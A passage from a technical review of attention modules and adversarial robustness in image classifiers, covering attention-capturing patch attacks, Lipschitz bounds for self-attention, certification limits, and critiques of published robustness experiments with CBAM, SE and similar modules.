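where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. At a weight of 0.5, the derivative with respect to the token's own score is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so raising the score by 0.1 adds about 0.025 to the weight. At a weight of 0.99 the derivative is 0.0099, and the same change adds only 0.001.

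When an attention layer gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes to the scores barely affect the weights, but larger changes can affect them substantially. With two tokens, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 correspond to a gap of 4.6 between the scores. Raising the lower score by 4.6 makes the weights equal, and raising it by 9.2 swaps them.

The effect on the output follows by adding up the weight changes, each multiplied by its value:

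$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \sum_i a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)\,v_i = a_j(v_j - o)$$

Raising a token's score pulls the output towards that token's value. In the review "dreadful slow film", "film" has a weight of 0.09 and a value of 0, and the output is −2.24, so the derivative of the output with respect to the score of "film" is $0.09 \times 2.24 = 0.20$. A word with no sentiment can therefore push the output towards neutral. If all the values were equal, changing the scores would not affect the output.

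The same two routes exist in modules that multiply features by a gate. If $F' = sF$, then $dF' = s\,dF + F\,ds$. A sigmoid gate is below 1, so the term $s\,dF$ can only shrink the disturbance. The sigmoid's slope, $s(1-s)$, never exceeds a quarter, but it is multiplied by $F$, which can be large. With a feature of 8 and a gate of 0.5, a shift of 0.4 in the sigmoid's input changes the output by about 0.8. An SE block offers some protection because it averages each channel over all locations before computing the gate. Over a 7 × 7 grid, this makes independent noise seven times smaller. CBAM also uses each channel's maximum, which a single extreme location can change.

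### Capture by one token

Consider one query and 196 image patches, all with a score of 0, so each patch has a weight of 0.5%. If one patch's score rises to 5, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 195} = \frac{148.4}{343.4} \approx 43\%$$

If one patch's score rises to 10 while the other 195 stay at 0, that patch receives about 99% of the attention weight. The derivative of its weight with respect to its score is only 0.005 at the undisturbed image, where all the weights are equal, but peaks at 0.25 when the score reaches 5.3. Someone who measured sensitivity only at the undisturbed image would wrongly conclude that the weights hardly respond.

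An attacker who controls one patch must make its single key match many different queries. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is feasible in a simplified layer with random inputs. They looked for the smallest change to one token that would give it at least 99% of the attention weight from more than 95% of the queries. The required change was smaller with larger query and key matrices, higher-dimensional vectors, and input means further from zero. A nonzero mean gathers the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, so a single key that moves towards the queries becomes the best match for nearly all of them.

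Trained transformers tend to meet these conditions. In the first layer, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices (the most they can stretch any vector) was 0.80 before training. It was 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in DeiT-B, which has the same design but was trained differently.

Lovisotto and colleagues also found that ordinary gradient-based attacks make little use of the weakness. In a typical case, the gradient through the attention weights was about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added a term to the attack's objective that rewards attention to the patch. They calculated this term from the scores before softmax, because softmax flattens the gradient.

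Tests of the attack used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the top left corner. The patch covered exactly one token, or 0.5% of the image. For one version of ViT-B that takes larger images, it covered 0.17%.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ordinary patch attack | Robust accuracy, attack that also targets attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
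| ViT-T (the smallest) | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |

The transformers did far worse than the convolutional network, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from captured attention. The ordinary attack had already brought ViT-T's accuracy to zero, and targeting attention never lowered accuracy by more than about 11 points. The ordinary attack may work mainly through the values, or it may also capture some attention. The comparison with ResNet-50 also depends on the patch's position, and Lovisotto and colleagues note that a patch in the centre could do more damage to a convolutional network.

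Their test of DETR, an object detector that applies a transformer to the features of a convolutional network, is clearer evidence for capture. One version of the attack only drew attention in the first transformer layer to a single token, out of at least 625, without using the detector's output. For a detector built on ResNet-101, this cut mean average precision, a standard detection score, from 54.4 to 2.1, while the ordinary attack cut it to 31.8. The attack on attention alone did more damage than the ordinary one in nine of 12 combinations of detector and patch size. Capturing attention can thus be enough to make at least this kind of detector fail.

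In the test on photographs, a random search that uses no gradients left ViT-B with 49.8% accuracy, but stronger attacks lowered it further.

In the same year, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, asked under which disturbances transformers are weaker than convolutional networks. They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs and let the attacker choose the patch. These are some of their results for two networks of similar size:

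| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One patch, without limit | 6.25% | 24.00% |
| One patch, each pixel value by at most 128/255 | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| One patch, each pixel value by at most 8/255 | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 0.5% of the pixels, all in one patch | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 0.5% of the pixels, anywhere in the image | 3.57% | 0.16% |

The transformer is less robust than the other network to a strong disturbance concentrated in one patch, but more robust to one that is weak or spread out. The last two rows are especially useful to compare because they have the same number of changed pixels.

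This is roughly what we would expect from the two routes, since a strong disturbance in a single patch can raise a score far enough to capture attention and a weak one cannot. Fu and colleagues also plotted the attention maps, which barely changed under an ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 0.003 but changed markedly under the patch attack. However, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 differ in many ways besides attention, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. ResNet-50 was also vulnerable when more patches were attacked. Attacking four patches reduced its accuracy to 1.04% and DeiT-S's to zero.

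These figures all come from classifiers that date from 2022 or earlier and were trained without adversarial training. They show how badly the design can fail, but newer networks need to be tested separately.

### Defences against capture

The simplest remedy is to spread the softmax weights more evenly. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* proposes temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the patch that had a score of 10 gets 43% of the weight instead of 99%. However, the division also flattens the weights the network needs, and capture is still possible because an attacker who can raise the patch's score to 20 brings its weight back to 99%.

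Other work supports spreading attention weights more widely. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes "token overfocusing", in which a transformer puts most of its weight on very few tokens, and its attention maps then change a lot under common corruptions such as noise. Reducing this concentration made the maps more stable. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection, sorts brain scans into five groups by how widely a transformer spreads its attention on them. Attacks did less damage in the groups with wider attention, both in an ordinary network and in an adversarially trained one. However, the groups contain different scans, and some may be easier to classify.

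More recent defences look for the patch itself. *ViTGuard* (2024) uses attention to detect adversarial inputs, including patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) handles several patches at once, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026) isolates suspicious tokens and applies random transformations to them.

Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that stronger or better-tuned attacks have usually weakened defences of this kind. A patch detector or filter therefore needs an adaptive test, which optimises the patch against the detector and the classifier together.

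### Lipschitz constants

An attack can only show that a network fails. To show that it cannot fail within some budget, one needs an upper limit on how much the output can change, and the Lipschitz constant provides this. A function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y$$

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $K$. Under the Euclidean norm, the constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, and that of ReLU is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give exact values of 1/2 for softmax and 1/4 for the sigmoid, where some earlier papers had used 1 for both. If the scores move by a total distance of 0.1, the softmax weights therefore move by at most 0.05.

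Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that dot-product self-attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Each attention score is a product of two tokens, so the size of one token determines how much the score changes when the other changes.

A case with three tokens shows how this happens. Let each token be a single number, with values 0, $t$ and $-t$, and let the query, key and value of a token all equal the token itself. For the token at 0 all the scores are 0, so its weights are equal and its output is the average, 0. Moving this token slightly tips the weights towards $t$ or $-t$. By Kim and colleagues' formula, its output then changes at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the tokens plus the token's own weight:

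$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{2t^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}$$

The rate is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. Since $t$ has no upper limit, no single $K$ covers all cases.

Kim and colleagues responded with a redesigned score formula, based on distances, that does have a constant. They also point out that ordinary attention has one if its inputs stay within a fixed range, though the constant then depends on the range. Real transformers come close to this situation, because normalization layers rescale the tokens before they enter the attention layer. (Normalization has a problem of its own. As Brau and colleagues note, its sensitivity grows without limit as the entries of a token become more alike.)

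Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derived a bound for this situation. For $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, a single attention head satisfies

$$\text{Lip} \le \sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n}$$

where $V$ is the value matrix, $A$ combines the query and key matrices, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest singular value. Quadrupling the number of tokens roughly doubles the bound, so it grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

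The square root arises because all $n$ tokens can put their whole weight on the same token. A change of size $\epsilon$ in that token's value then appears in all $n$ outputs, so the total change has length $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. With 196 patches, the values alone amplify the change 14-fold. At the opposite extreme, where all tokens are identical and the value matrix is the identity, the local constant (the largest amplification of very small changes at a given input) is 1.

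Ordinary text falls between these extremes. Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants in attention layers of two language models, BERT and GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens. In a pretrained BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the constants grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ with passage length $n$, so a layer was about twice as sensitive on a passage 16 times as long. On inputs built to be difficult, they grew like $\sqrt{n}$. In the pretrained GPT-2 they could grow even faster, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors.

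### A bound that depends on the weights

The limit from Castin and colleagues is the same whether the weights are even or concentrated. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, made the weights part of the bound. With $X$ for the tokens, $P$ for the full grid of attention weights and $p_i$ for its row $i$, the local constant of one head is at most

$$\|W_V\|\Big(\underbrace{\|P\|}_{\text{values}} + \underbrace{2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \big\|\text{diag}(p_i) - p_ip_i^\top\big\|}_{\text{scores}}\Big)$$

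The two terms correspond to the two routes. The matrix in the second term is the table of softmax derivatives $a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$ for one query. Its size can be worked out for the cases already discussed:

| Weights of one query | Size of the softmax derivative |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 196 equal weights | 0.005 |

The scores therefore have the most influence when two tokens split the attention weight equally, and the least when one token has nearly all the weight or all tokens have the same weight. The term for the values, by contrast, equals 1 when all weights are equal and reaches $\sqrt{n}$ when every token attends to the same token.

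This helps explain how *PatchGuard* can associate concentrated attention with vulnerability while Yudin and colleagues argue that very concentrated attention is stabilising. Concentration makes the weights less sensitive to small changes in the scores, but it also makes the output more sensitive to changes in the token that receives most of the attention. The derivative also doesn't cover changes large enough to shift attention to a different token. Completely even weights limit both kinds of sensitivity, but they don't select any tokens over others.

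For ViT-L, a large transformer, the new bound was much tighter than earlier ones on ImageNet photographs. One earlier bound, from the SpecFormer defence, contains a factor of $n(n+1)$, which is 38,612 for 196 patches.

A lower local Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a network robust. Yudin and colleagues trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-100 with a penalty on the softmax term, and the constant fell considerably. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255, robust accuracy rose from 2.10% to 3.62%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.05% to 88.83%.

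### What a bound can certify

If the Lipschitz constant $L$ of a whole classifier is known, it yields a guarantee for each input. Let the margin $M$ be the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. A change of length $r$ in the list of scores can shrink this gap by at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$, so the predicted class cannot change as long as the perturbation of the input is shorter than

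$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Brau and colleagues call this number a certificate. It holds against every attack within the radius, known or unknown, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

With a margin of 2 and $L = 1$, the radius is 1.41. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows a perturbation of Euclidean length up to 1.74, since each image has 3,072 values. Even with $L = 1$, then, the radius would be slightly too small to guarantee robustness across that budget. With $L = 100$, the radius shrinks to 0.014.

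The certificate also has two limits that a better bound would not remove. It shows that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct, and it covers only perturbations shorter than the radius. A 16 × 16 pixel patch contains 768 colour values, and if each can change by up to 1, the perturbation can have a length of up to 27.7. A certificate with a radius of 1.41 therefore gives no guarantee against the patches that capture attention.

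A bound for a single attention layer is even further from a guarantee. A certificate needs the largest constant anywhere within the radius, but the local constant at an image describes only very small changes to that image. In the example with 196 equal scores, the slope at the starting point was one-fiftieth of the slope further along.

The usual way to bound a whole network is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of its layers. A residual block's constant is at most 1 plus the constant of the correction it adds to its input. If each correction has a constant of 1, the bound for 16 blocks is $2^{16} = 65{,}536$, even if no perturbation of a real input grows by nearly that much.

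In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language transformers with 145 million parameters, modifying the attention and residual connections so that the whole network had a Lipschitz bound. With a bound below 10, the network predicted 21% of the next tokens correctly. When it matched the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary network, its bound had grown to $10^{264}$.

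A bound of that size certifies nothing, but it doesn't prove that the network is fragile either. Newhouse and colleagues found that their network's largest activation on a sample batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary network, so their network was operating very far from the worst case.

Simpler networks with smaller bounds can be more robust in practice. The same researchers compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers without attention, both with about 45% clean accuracy. The one with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619.

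As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. Randomized smoothing, which works with any network, can instead provide a guarantee for a classifier with attention. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. A clearer majority gives a larger certified radius. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and each prediction requires many runs of the network.

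## Testing whether an added attention module makes a network more robust

Lipschitz bounds are too loose to show whether a particular module makes a particular classifier more robust, so engineers have to test this by experiment. They train a network with and without the module, disturb the inputs of both versions, and compare the results. The module's effect is often small, and flaws in the test can easily produce a larger difference. The comparisons discussed here use networks trained without adversarial examples.

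### Two networks that differ only in the module

A module may change a network's robustness by making the network bigger. Berghouse, Bebis and Tavakkoli (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Attention on Mammogram Classification*, compared three networks with and without SE, ECA and CBAM. By their count, ResNet-50 grew from 23.6 million parameters to 63.9 million with SE or CBAM, while ECA added almost none. One control is a plain network widened until it has as many parameters as the network with the module. A stricter control keeps the module but gives it the same input for every image, so its attention weights no longer depend on the image. If that version is just as robust, the robustness does not come from attention.

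Researchers should also report the module's settings. *Robust Principles* (2023) attributes two contradictory results on SE blocks in adversarially trained networks to different values of the reduction ratio $r$.

The networks with and without the attention module need the same data and training schedule. Puhan and Priya also used identical starting weights for the layers that appeared in both of their networks. They measured only accuracy on clean inputs, but the same design would work for a robustness test.

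Identical training settings can still favour one network. Berghouse and colleagues found that the choice of learning rate affected plain ResNet-50 more than the versions with an attention module. A badly chosen rate would hurt the plain network most and make attention look better than it is. Tuning each network separately, with the same number of trials, is safer.

Testers then need to repeat the whole comparison with different random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.65 points, as in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, then with five runs per network, the difference in mean accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points. A gap of less than 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. Robust accuracy may vary more than clean accuracy, so testers should measure its spread directly.

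A comparison should include all the repeated runs. Berghouse and colleagues trained each network more than 40 times, which is unusually thorough, but they kept only the 30 best scores. Dropping the worst runs shrinks the spread and makes differences look more significant than they are. Even so, only two of their nine combinations of network and module were significantly better than the plain network, averaged over image sizes and types of abnormality.

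### Budgets and attacks

Networks trained on clean images usually lose nearly all their accuracy at the common perturbation budget of 8/255, and a test cannot rank two networks that both score 0%. Smaller budgets, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 out of 255, are more informative. Another option is to search for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted class and compare the two networks' medians.

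An attack budget $\epsilon$ means little without the norm, the pixel scale, the step size and the number of steps. An attack that starts from the clean image and takes $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ can change a pixel value by at most $K\alpha$, so it can't reach its stated budget if $K\alpha < \epsilon$. Testers should keep adding steps and random starting points until robust accuracy stops falling.

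AutoAttack is a sensible minimum for testing robustness. The results of Square Attack, its gradient-free part, are worth reporting separately because comparing them with the results of the gradient-based attacks can reveal gradient masking.

AutoAttack's objectives depend only on the network's output, so testers also need an attack aimed at the attention layer itself. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) gives an example of what can happen there. An attack meant to produce the class "bloodhound" drew some attention heads away from the main object and towards something in the background that slightly resembled the dog. For most modules, an attacker can try to change the class and the weights together:

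$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\,\|u(x+\delta) - u(x)\|^2$$

Here $u$ is the module's scores before the sigmoid or softmax, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attack prioritizes changing them. The second term's gradient is zero at $\delta = 0$, so the attack should start from a random point. A large $\lambda$ can make the attack use up the allowed perturbation on changing attention weights without changing the predicted class. Testers should therefore try several values of $\lambda$, including 0, and count an image as robust only if the attack fails at every value.

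To test whether a successful attack depended on changing the attention weights, one can run the network on the attacked image but replace the attention weights with those from the clean image. If the network then predicts the correct class, the attack depended on that change.

Results for common corruptions should be separate from these and include both the accuracy under corruption and the drop from clean accuracy. Suppose fog lowers one network's accuracy from 90% to 72% and another's from 80% to 66%. The first is still more accurate in fog, but it keeps only 80% of its clean accuracy, while the second keeps 82.5%.

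*Your Attention Matters* (2025) compares five attention formulas and finds that the best one can depend on how robustness is measured. Ordinary softmax makes the weights each token gives add up to one. Doubly stochastic attention does the same for the weights each token receives, so no token can collect most of the attention. When only the training images were corrupted, softmax had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, but doubly stochastic attention kept a slightly larger share of the accuracy it had without corruption. Softmax did best when only the test images had fog, which is closer to the usual corruption test.

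### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, which hides a network's weaknesses from gradient-based attacks, can come from a saturated gate as well as from very large class scores. If the input to a sigmoid gate is 20, the gate differs from 1 by about two billionths. In 32-bit arithmetic it rounds to exactly 1 and the slope $s(1-s)$ becomes exactly 0, so the attack gets no information about how to close the gate. The gradient still passes through the features that the gate multiplies, so the attack lowers accuracy somewhat and seems to work. This makes partial masking harder to notice than a gradient of zero everywhere.

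Hard attention selects some image regions and discards the others. As Jetley and colleagues point out, this choice is not differentiable, so an attacker cannot use an ordinary gradient attack to find out how to change it. If the network also chooses regions at random, the attacker has to average over many runs.

Some patterns in the results suggest masking or another fault in the attack:

- Robust accuracy rises with the budget. This is impossible for a perfect attack, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation.
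- Accuracy stays above chance at a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the attacker could turn every image grey.
- FGSM does more damage than PGD with the same budget.
- A gradient-free attack, or one computed on a different network, does more damage than a direct gradient attack.
- Random perturbations succeed on images where PGD failed.

The first pattern is weak evidence of gradient masking if it appears only under FGSM, because a single large step can overshoot. The gradients may still be unreliable even if none of the five patterns appears.

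### ResNet-50 with and without CBAM

The published comparisons under attack fall well short of this procedure. None of the four discussed below used AutoAttack or an attack aimed at the attention module. Agrawal and colleagues published the most detailed figures. They trained ResNet-50 with and without CBAM on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the PGD results converted from error rates:

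| Attack | CIFAR-10: plain | CIFAR-10: CBAM | CIFAR-100: plain | CIFAR-100: CBAM | Fashion-MNIST: plain | Fashion-MNIST: CBAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.03 | 80.40 | 77.20 | 75.69 | 89.89 | 92.73 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 13.57 | 0.37 | 13.40 | 19.29 | 42.42 | 17.59 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 12.40 | 1.79 | 4.20 | 5.43 | 6.63 | 6.85 |
| FGSM, 0.2 | 11.34 | 5.95 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 6.73 | 6.89 |
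| FGSM, 0.3 | 9.30 | 6.85 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 7.16 | 7.22 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 12.60 | 4.32 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding CBAM appears to make a network much less robust to FGSM attacks at 0.05 on CIFAR-10, but moderately more robust on CIFAR-100. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that attention may help when there are many classes.

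The first problem is that the attack budgets are too large. The smallest is 0.05, or about 13/255, and the PGD budget of 0.2 is more than six times the usual 8/255. The table therefore has no results at smaller budgets, where two undefended networks are most likely to differ.

In the CIFAR-10 column for CBAM, accuracy also rises with the budget, from 0.37% to 6.85%. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 could reuse the perturbations that worked at 0.05, so the true robust accuracy at 0.3 is at most 0.37%. FGSM is too weak here because it always takes the full step, even when a shorter one would lower accuracy more.

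The plain network's 13.57% accuracy is close to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, and five steps of PGD reduced it to 0.02%. Each step had a size of 0.01, so if this was standard PGD starting from the clean image, the attack could change a pixel value by at most 0.05. In that case, the plain network's apparent 13-point lead disappears under a stronger attack with the same budget, as does most of its 25-point lead on Fashion-MNIST.

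CIFAR-100 is the only dataset where CBAM keeps an advantage under PGD, with 12.60% accuracy against 0.17% for the plain network after five steps. But there are signs of gradient masking. PGD should be a stronger attack than FGSM, and on the plain network it always was. On the CBAM network, ten PGD steps, which can reach a perturbation of 0.1, left 6.59% accuracy, while a single FGSM step of 0.1 left 5.43%. Twenty PGD steps left 2.84%, while FGSM at 0.2 left 1.39%.

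Attacks computed on other networks support the same conclusion. At a budget of 0.05, direct FGSM reduced the CBAM network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 19.29%, while FGSM images computed on plain ResNet-50 reduced it to 18.30% and those computed on VGG-16 to 15.74%. Both transferred attacks therefore did more damage than the direct attack, even though they didn't use the CBAM network's parameters. The VGG-16 images reduced plain ResNet-50's accuracy to 16.23%, so the two networks were almost equally vulnerable to an attack fitted to neither.

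The evidence for gradient masking isn't conclusive. Running PGD directly on the CBAM network did more damage than transferring PGD images from the other networks, so the CBAM network's gradients evidently carry some useful information. But accuracy was still falling at twenty steps, and a stronger attack could well remove the rest of the advantage.

The CIFAR-10 networks were probably poorly trained, which further weakens the explanation based on the number of classes, because poor training could also affect robustness. The plain network's clean accuracy is normal for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, but it is only 83.03% on CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues' undefended network reached 95.2%. A better test would train both networks separately on all of CIFAR-100 and on ten of its classes, with several seeds each.

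### Bird photographs at small budgets

Jetley and colleagues did test small budgets. They attacked VGG with and without attention pooling at two layers, using FGSM on photographs of 200 bird species. Their measure was the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes:

| Largest change to a pixel value, out of 255 | VGG with attention | Plain VGG | Effect of attention, in points |
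| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.78% | 58.58% | −4.80 |
| 2 | 76.00% | 78.27% | −2.27 |
| 4 | 89.90% | 89.99% | −0.09 |
| 8 | 95.27% | 94.89% | +0.38 |
| 16 | 97.60% | 96.46% | +1.14 |

The network with attention had a 4.8-point advantage at the smallest budget, no advantage at four times that budget, and a slight disadvantage at larger budgets. If the test covered all 5,794 test images, the sampling error on the 4.8-point advantage is about 0.9 points, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain it. The variation between training runs is unknown. The abstract's phrase "improved robustness" is less accurate than the introduction's description of limited resistance at low and moderate noise.

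A fooling rate also includes images that the network had already misclassified. Those images often lie close to a boundary between classes, so their predicted class changes easily. Plain VGG misclassified 34.64% of undisturbed bird photographs and the attention network 26.80%. If the attack at budget 1 changed the predicted class of all of these images, it also changed 36.6% of plain VGG's correct predictions and 36.9% of the attention network's. The assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the attention network's better clean accuracy could account for the whole difference in fooling rate.

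*Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also used FGSM on bird photographs, and compared learned attention maps with maps from people. For VGG, human maps gave a lower fooling rate (58.0%) than the three kinds of map learned without human supervision (58.8% to 63.7%). Human maps were also slightly better for AlexNet. For ResNet, one of the learned maps had a lower fooling rate than human maps (76.1% against 77.1%), although the paper concludes that human attention gives the highest robustness.

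An attacker presumably cannot change an attention map that people supplied in advance. If so, these small differences suggest that FGSM did most of its damage through the features rather than by redirecting attention. An attack designed to change the map might still have larger effects.

### Medical images

Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls attention "a reliable and effective strategy for increasing robust accuracy without sacrifice". The abstract adds that robust accuracy improved by up to 16% in typical cases and up to 2,700% in extreme ones. The experiments added a soft attention block near the end of two networks and used PGD on three diagnostic tasks. The results are much more mixed than the abstract:

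| Task | ResNet-50 with attention, compared with plain | InceptionResNetV2 with attention, compared with plain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying skin lesions | Much more robust; clean accuracy 88.0% against 90.5% | Nearly the same, slightly better |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | More robust at budgets above 0.02; clean accuracy 81.8% against 83.2% | Nearly the same, slightly worse |
| Detecting a collapsed lung | 1 to 2 points less accurate until both reach 80.5% at 0.32 | Clearly less robust |

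Attention helped in two of six comparisons and clearly hurt in one. On the lung X-rays, InceptionResNetV2 with attention did worse than random guessing once the budget exceeded 0.00125, about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The plain network was still usable at four times that budget. Adding attention also lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by one to three points on every task. The paper's conclusion, that attention is beneficial or at least not harmful in most cases, is more careful than its abstract.

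Even a modest gain in accuracy is a large percentage increase when the plain network's accuracy is near zero. A rise from 0.5% to 14%, for instance, is an increase of 2,700%, although the better network still gets 86% of the images wrong. Robustness comparisons should therefore use percentage points.

By Wasserman's description, the networks also differed in their use of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off features. The ResNet-50 version with attention used dropout and the plain version did not, while for InceptionResNetV2 only the plain version used it. Attention helped only in ResNet-50, where it was combined with dropout. This may be a coincidence, especially with one training run per network, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of attention from that of dropout.

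The ResNet-50 result for lung X-rays needs another check. With a budget of 0.32, an attacker can change every pixel by nearly a third of the brightness range, and an undefended network should not keep 80.5% accuracy against such an attack. Either the attack failed or the network assigned the more common diagnosis to nearly every image. A network that always predicts "no collapsed lung" is perfectly robust but can't detect a collapsed lung. Measuring accuracy separately for each diagnosis would show whether this happened, and running AutoAttack would help show whether the attack failed.

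### Noise and a new orchard

The results are somewhat better for random noise. Fein-Ashley, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, added three modules to ResNet-18 and classified radar images of ten kinds of target. They ran each test three times:

| Module | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
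| None | 97.26% | 95.33% | 1.93 points |
| CBAM | 97.66% | 96.63% | 1.03 points |
| SE | 97.45% | 96.07% | 1.38 points |
| ECA | 97.30% | 95.53% | 1.77 points |

CBAM's lead over the plain network grew from 0.40 points on clean images to 1.30 points with noise, so better clean accuracy explains less than a third of the lead with noise. CBAM's worst run with noise (96.33%) was also better than the plain network's best (95.56%). This is the most consistent evidence of a benefit among these studies, but the benefit is small. A lead of 1.30 points means about 31 fewer errors on 2,425 test images.

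The test covers only one kind of noise at one strength. Fein-Ashley and colleagues write that they added noise to every image in the dataset, so the training images may have been noisy too. If they were, the experiment measures learning from noisy images more than robustness to unexpected noise. Either way, it provides no evidence about robustness to deliberate attacks.

A change of surroundings is harder to imitate by adding noise to images. Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues trained networks on 1,366 public images of peach leaves and then tested them on leaves from a commercial orchard. They measured performance with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common types of damage equal weight. They concluded that CBAM gives no protection by itself because macro F1 fell by an average of 0.260 in three networks with CBAM and 0.197 in eleven plain networks.

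The two averages cover different sets of networks. Only three of the plain networks have a counterpart with CBAM, and for these the comparison looks like this:

| Network | F1 loss, plain | F1 loss, CBAM | Orchard leaves correct, plain | Orchard leaves correct, CBAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNetB3 | −0.005 | 0.257 | 30 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.006 | 0.222 | 27 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
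| EfficientNetB5 | 0.340 | 0.301 | 27 of 37 | 28 of 37 |

Among matched networks, those with CBAM classified at least as many orchard leaves correctly as those without it. CBAM looks even worse in this comparison when judged by average F1 loss, which is 0.260 with CBAM and 0.114 without it.

The size of the test set probably explains the contradiction. The whole orchard collection contains only seven leaves damaged by chewing insects, so the 37 test leaves should include one or two. The orchard has four classes, so this class determines a quarter of the macro F1. If the test set has only one such leaf and the network misclassifies it, the score can fall by 0.25, almost exactly the gap between the two versions of EfficientNetB3. The F1 scores before and after the move also cover different classes, since the public images include two types of damage that did not occur in the orchard.

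Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest that CBAM makes networks more adaptable, because EfficientNetB3 with CBAM did best after further training on fewer than 150 orchard leaves. It classified 35 of the 37 test leaves correctly, while the version without CBAM classified 32. The two versions of EfficientNetB5 tied at 31. A difference of three leaves is too small to establish an advantage. To choose between these networks, a grower would need a few dozen labelled leaves of each type from the orchard.

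## Combining attention with adversarial training in convolutional networks

Undefended networks fail under strong attacks at the usual perturbation sizes, so an engineer who needs robust accuracy will use adversarial training and must then decide whether to add attention. In published results, the effect of adding attention ranges from a loss of about 4 points of robust accuracy to a gain of about 10, with both extremes on ImageNet.

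### Feature denoising

A small change to the pixels can grow as it passes through a network. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows this with feature maps from the middle of an undefended ResNet-50, given a photograph of a digital clock. On the clean image, the activity was mostly at meaningful parts of the scene. After a PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, it spread across the whole map, and the network classified the clock as a space heater. Xie and colleagues treated the extra activity as noise and tried to remove it by averaging.

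Xie and colleagues' denoising block is a non-local block with softmax weights, except that it averages the features themselves instead of learned transformations of them. A 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels, and a shortcut adds back the block's input to preserve useful signal. They put four of these blocks into ResNet-152, one at the end of each stage.

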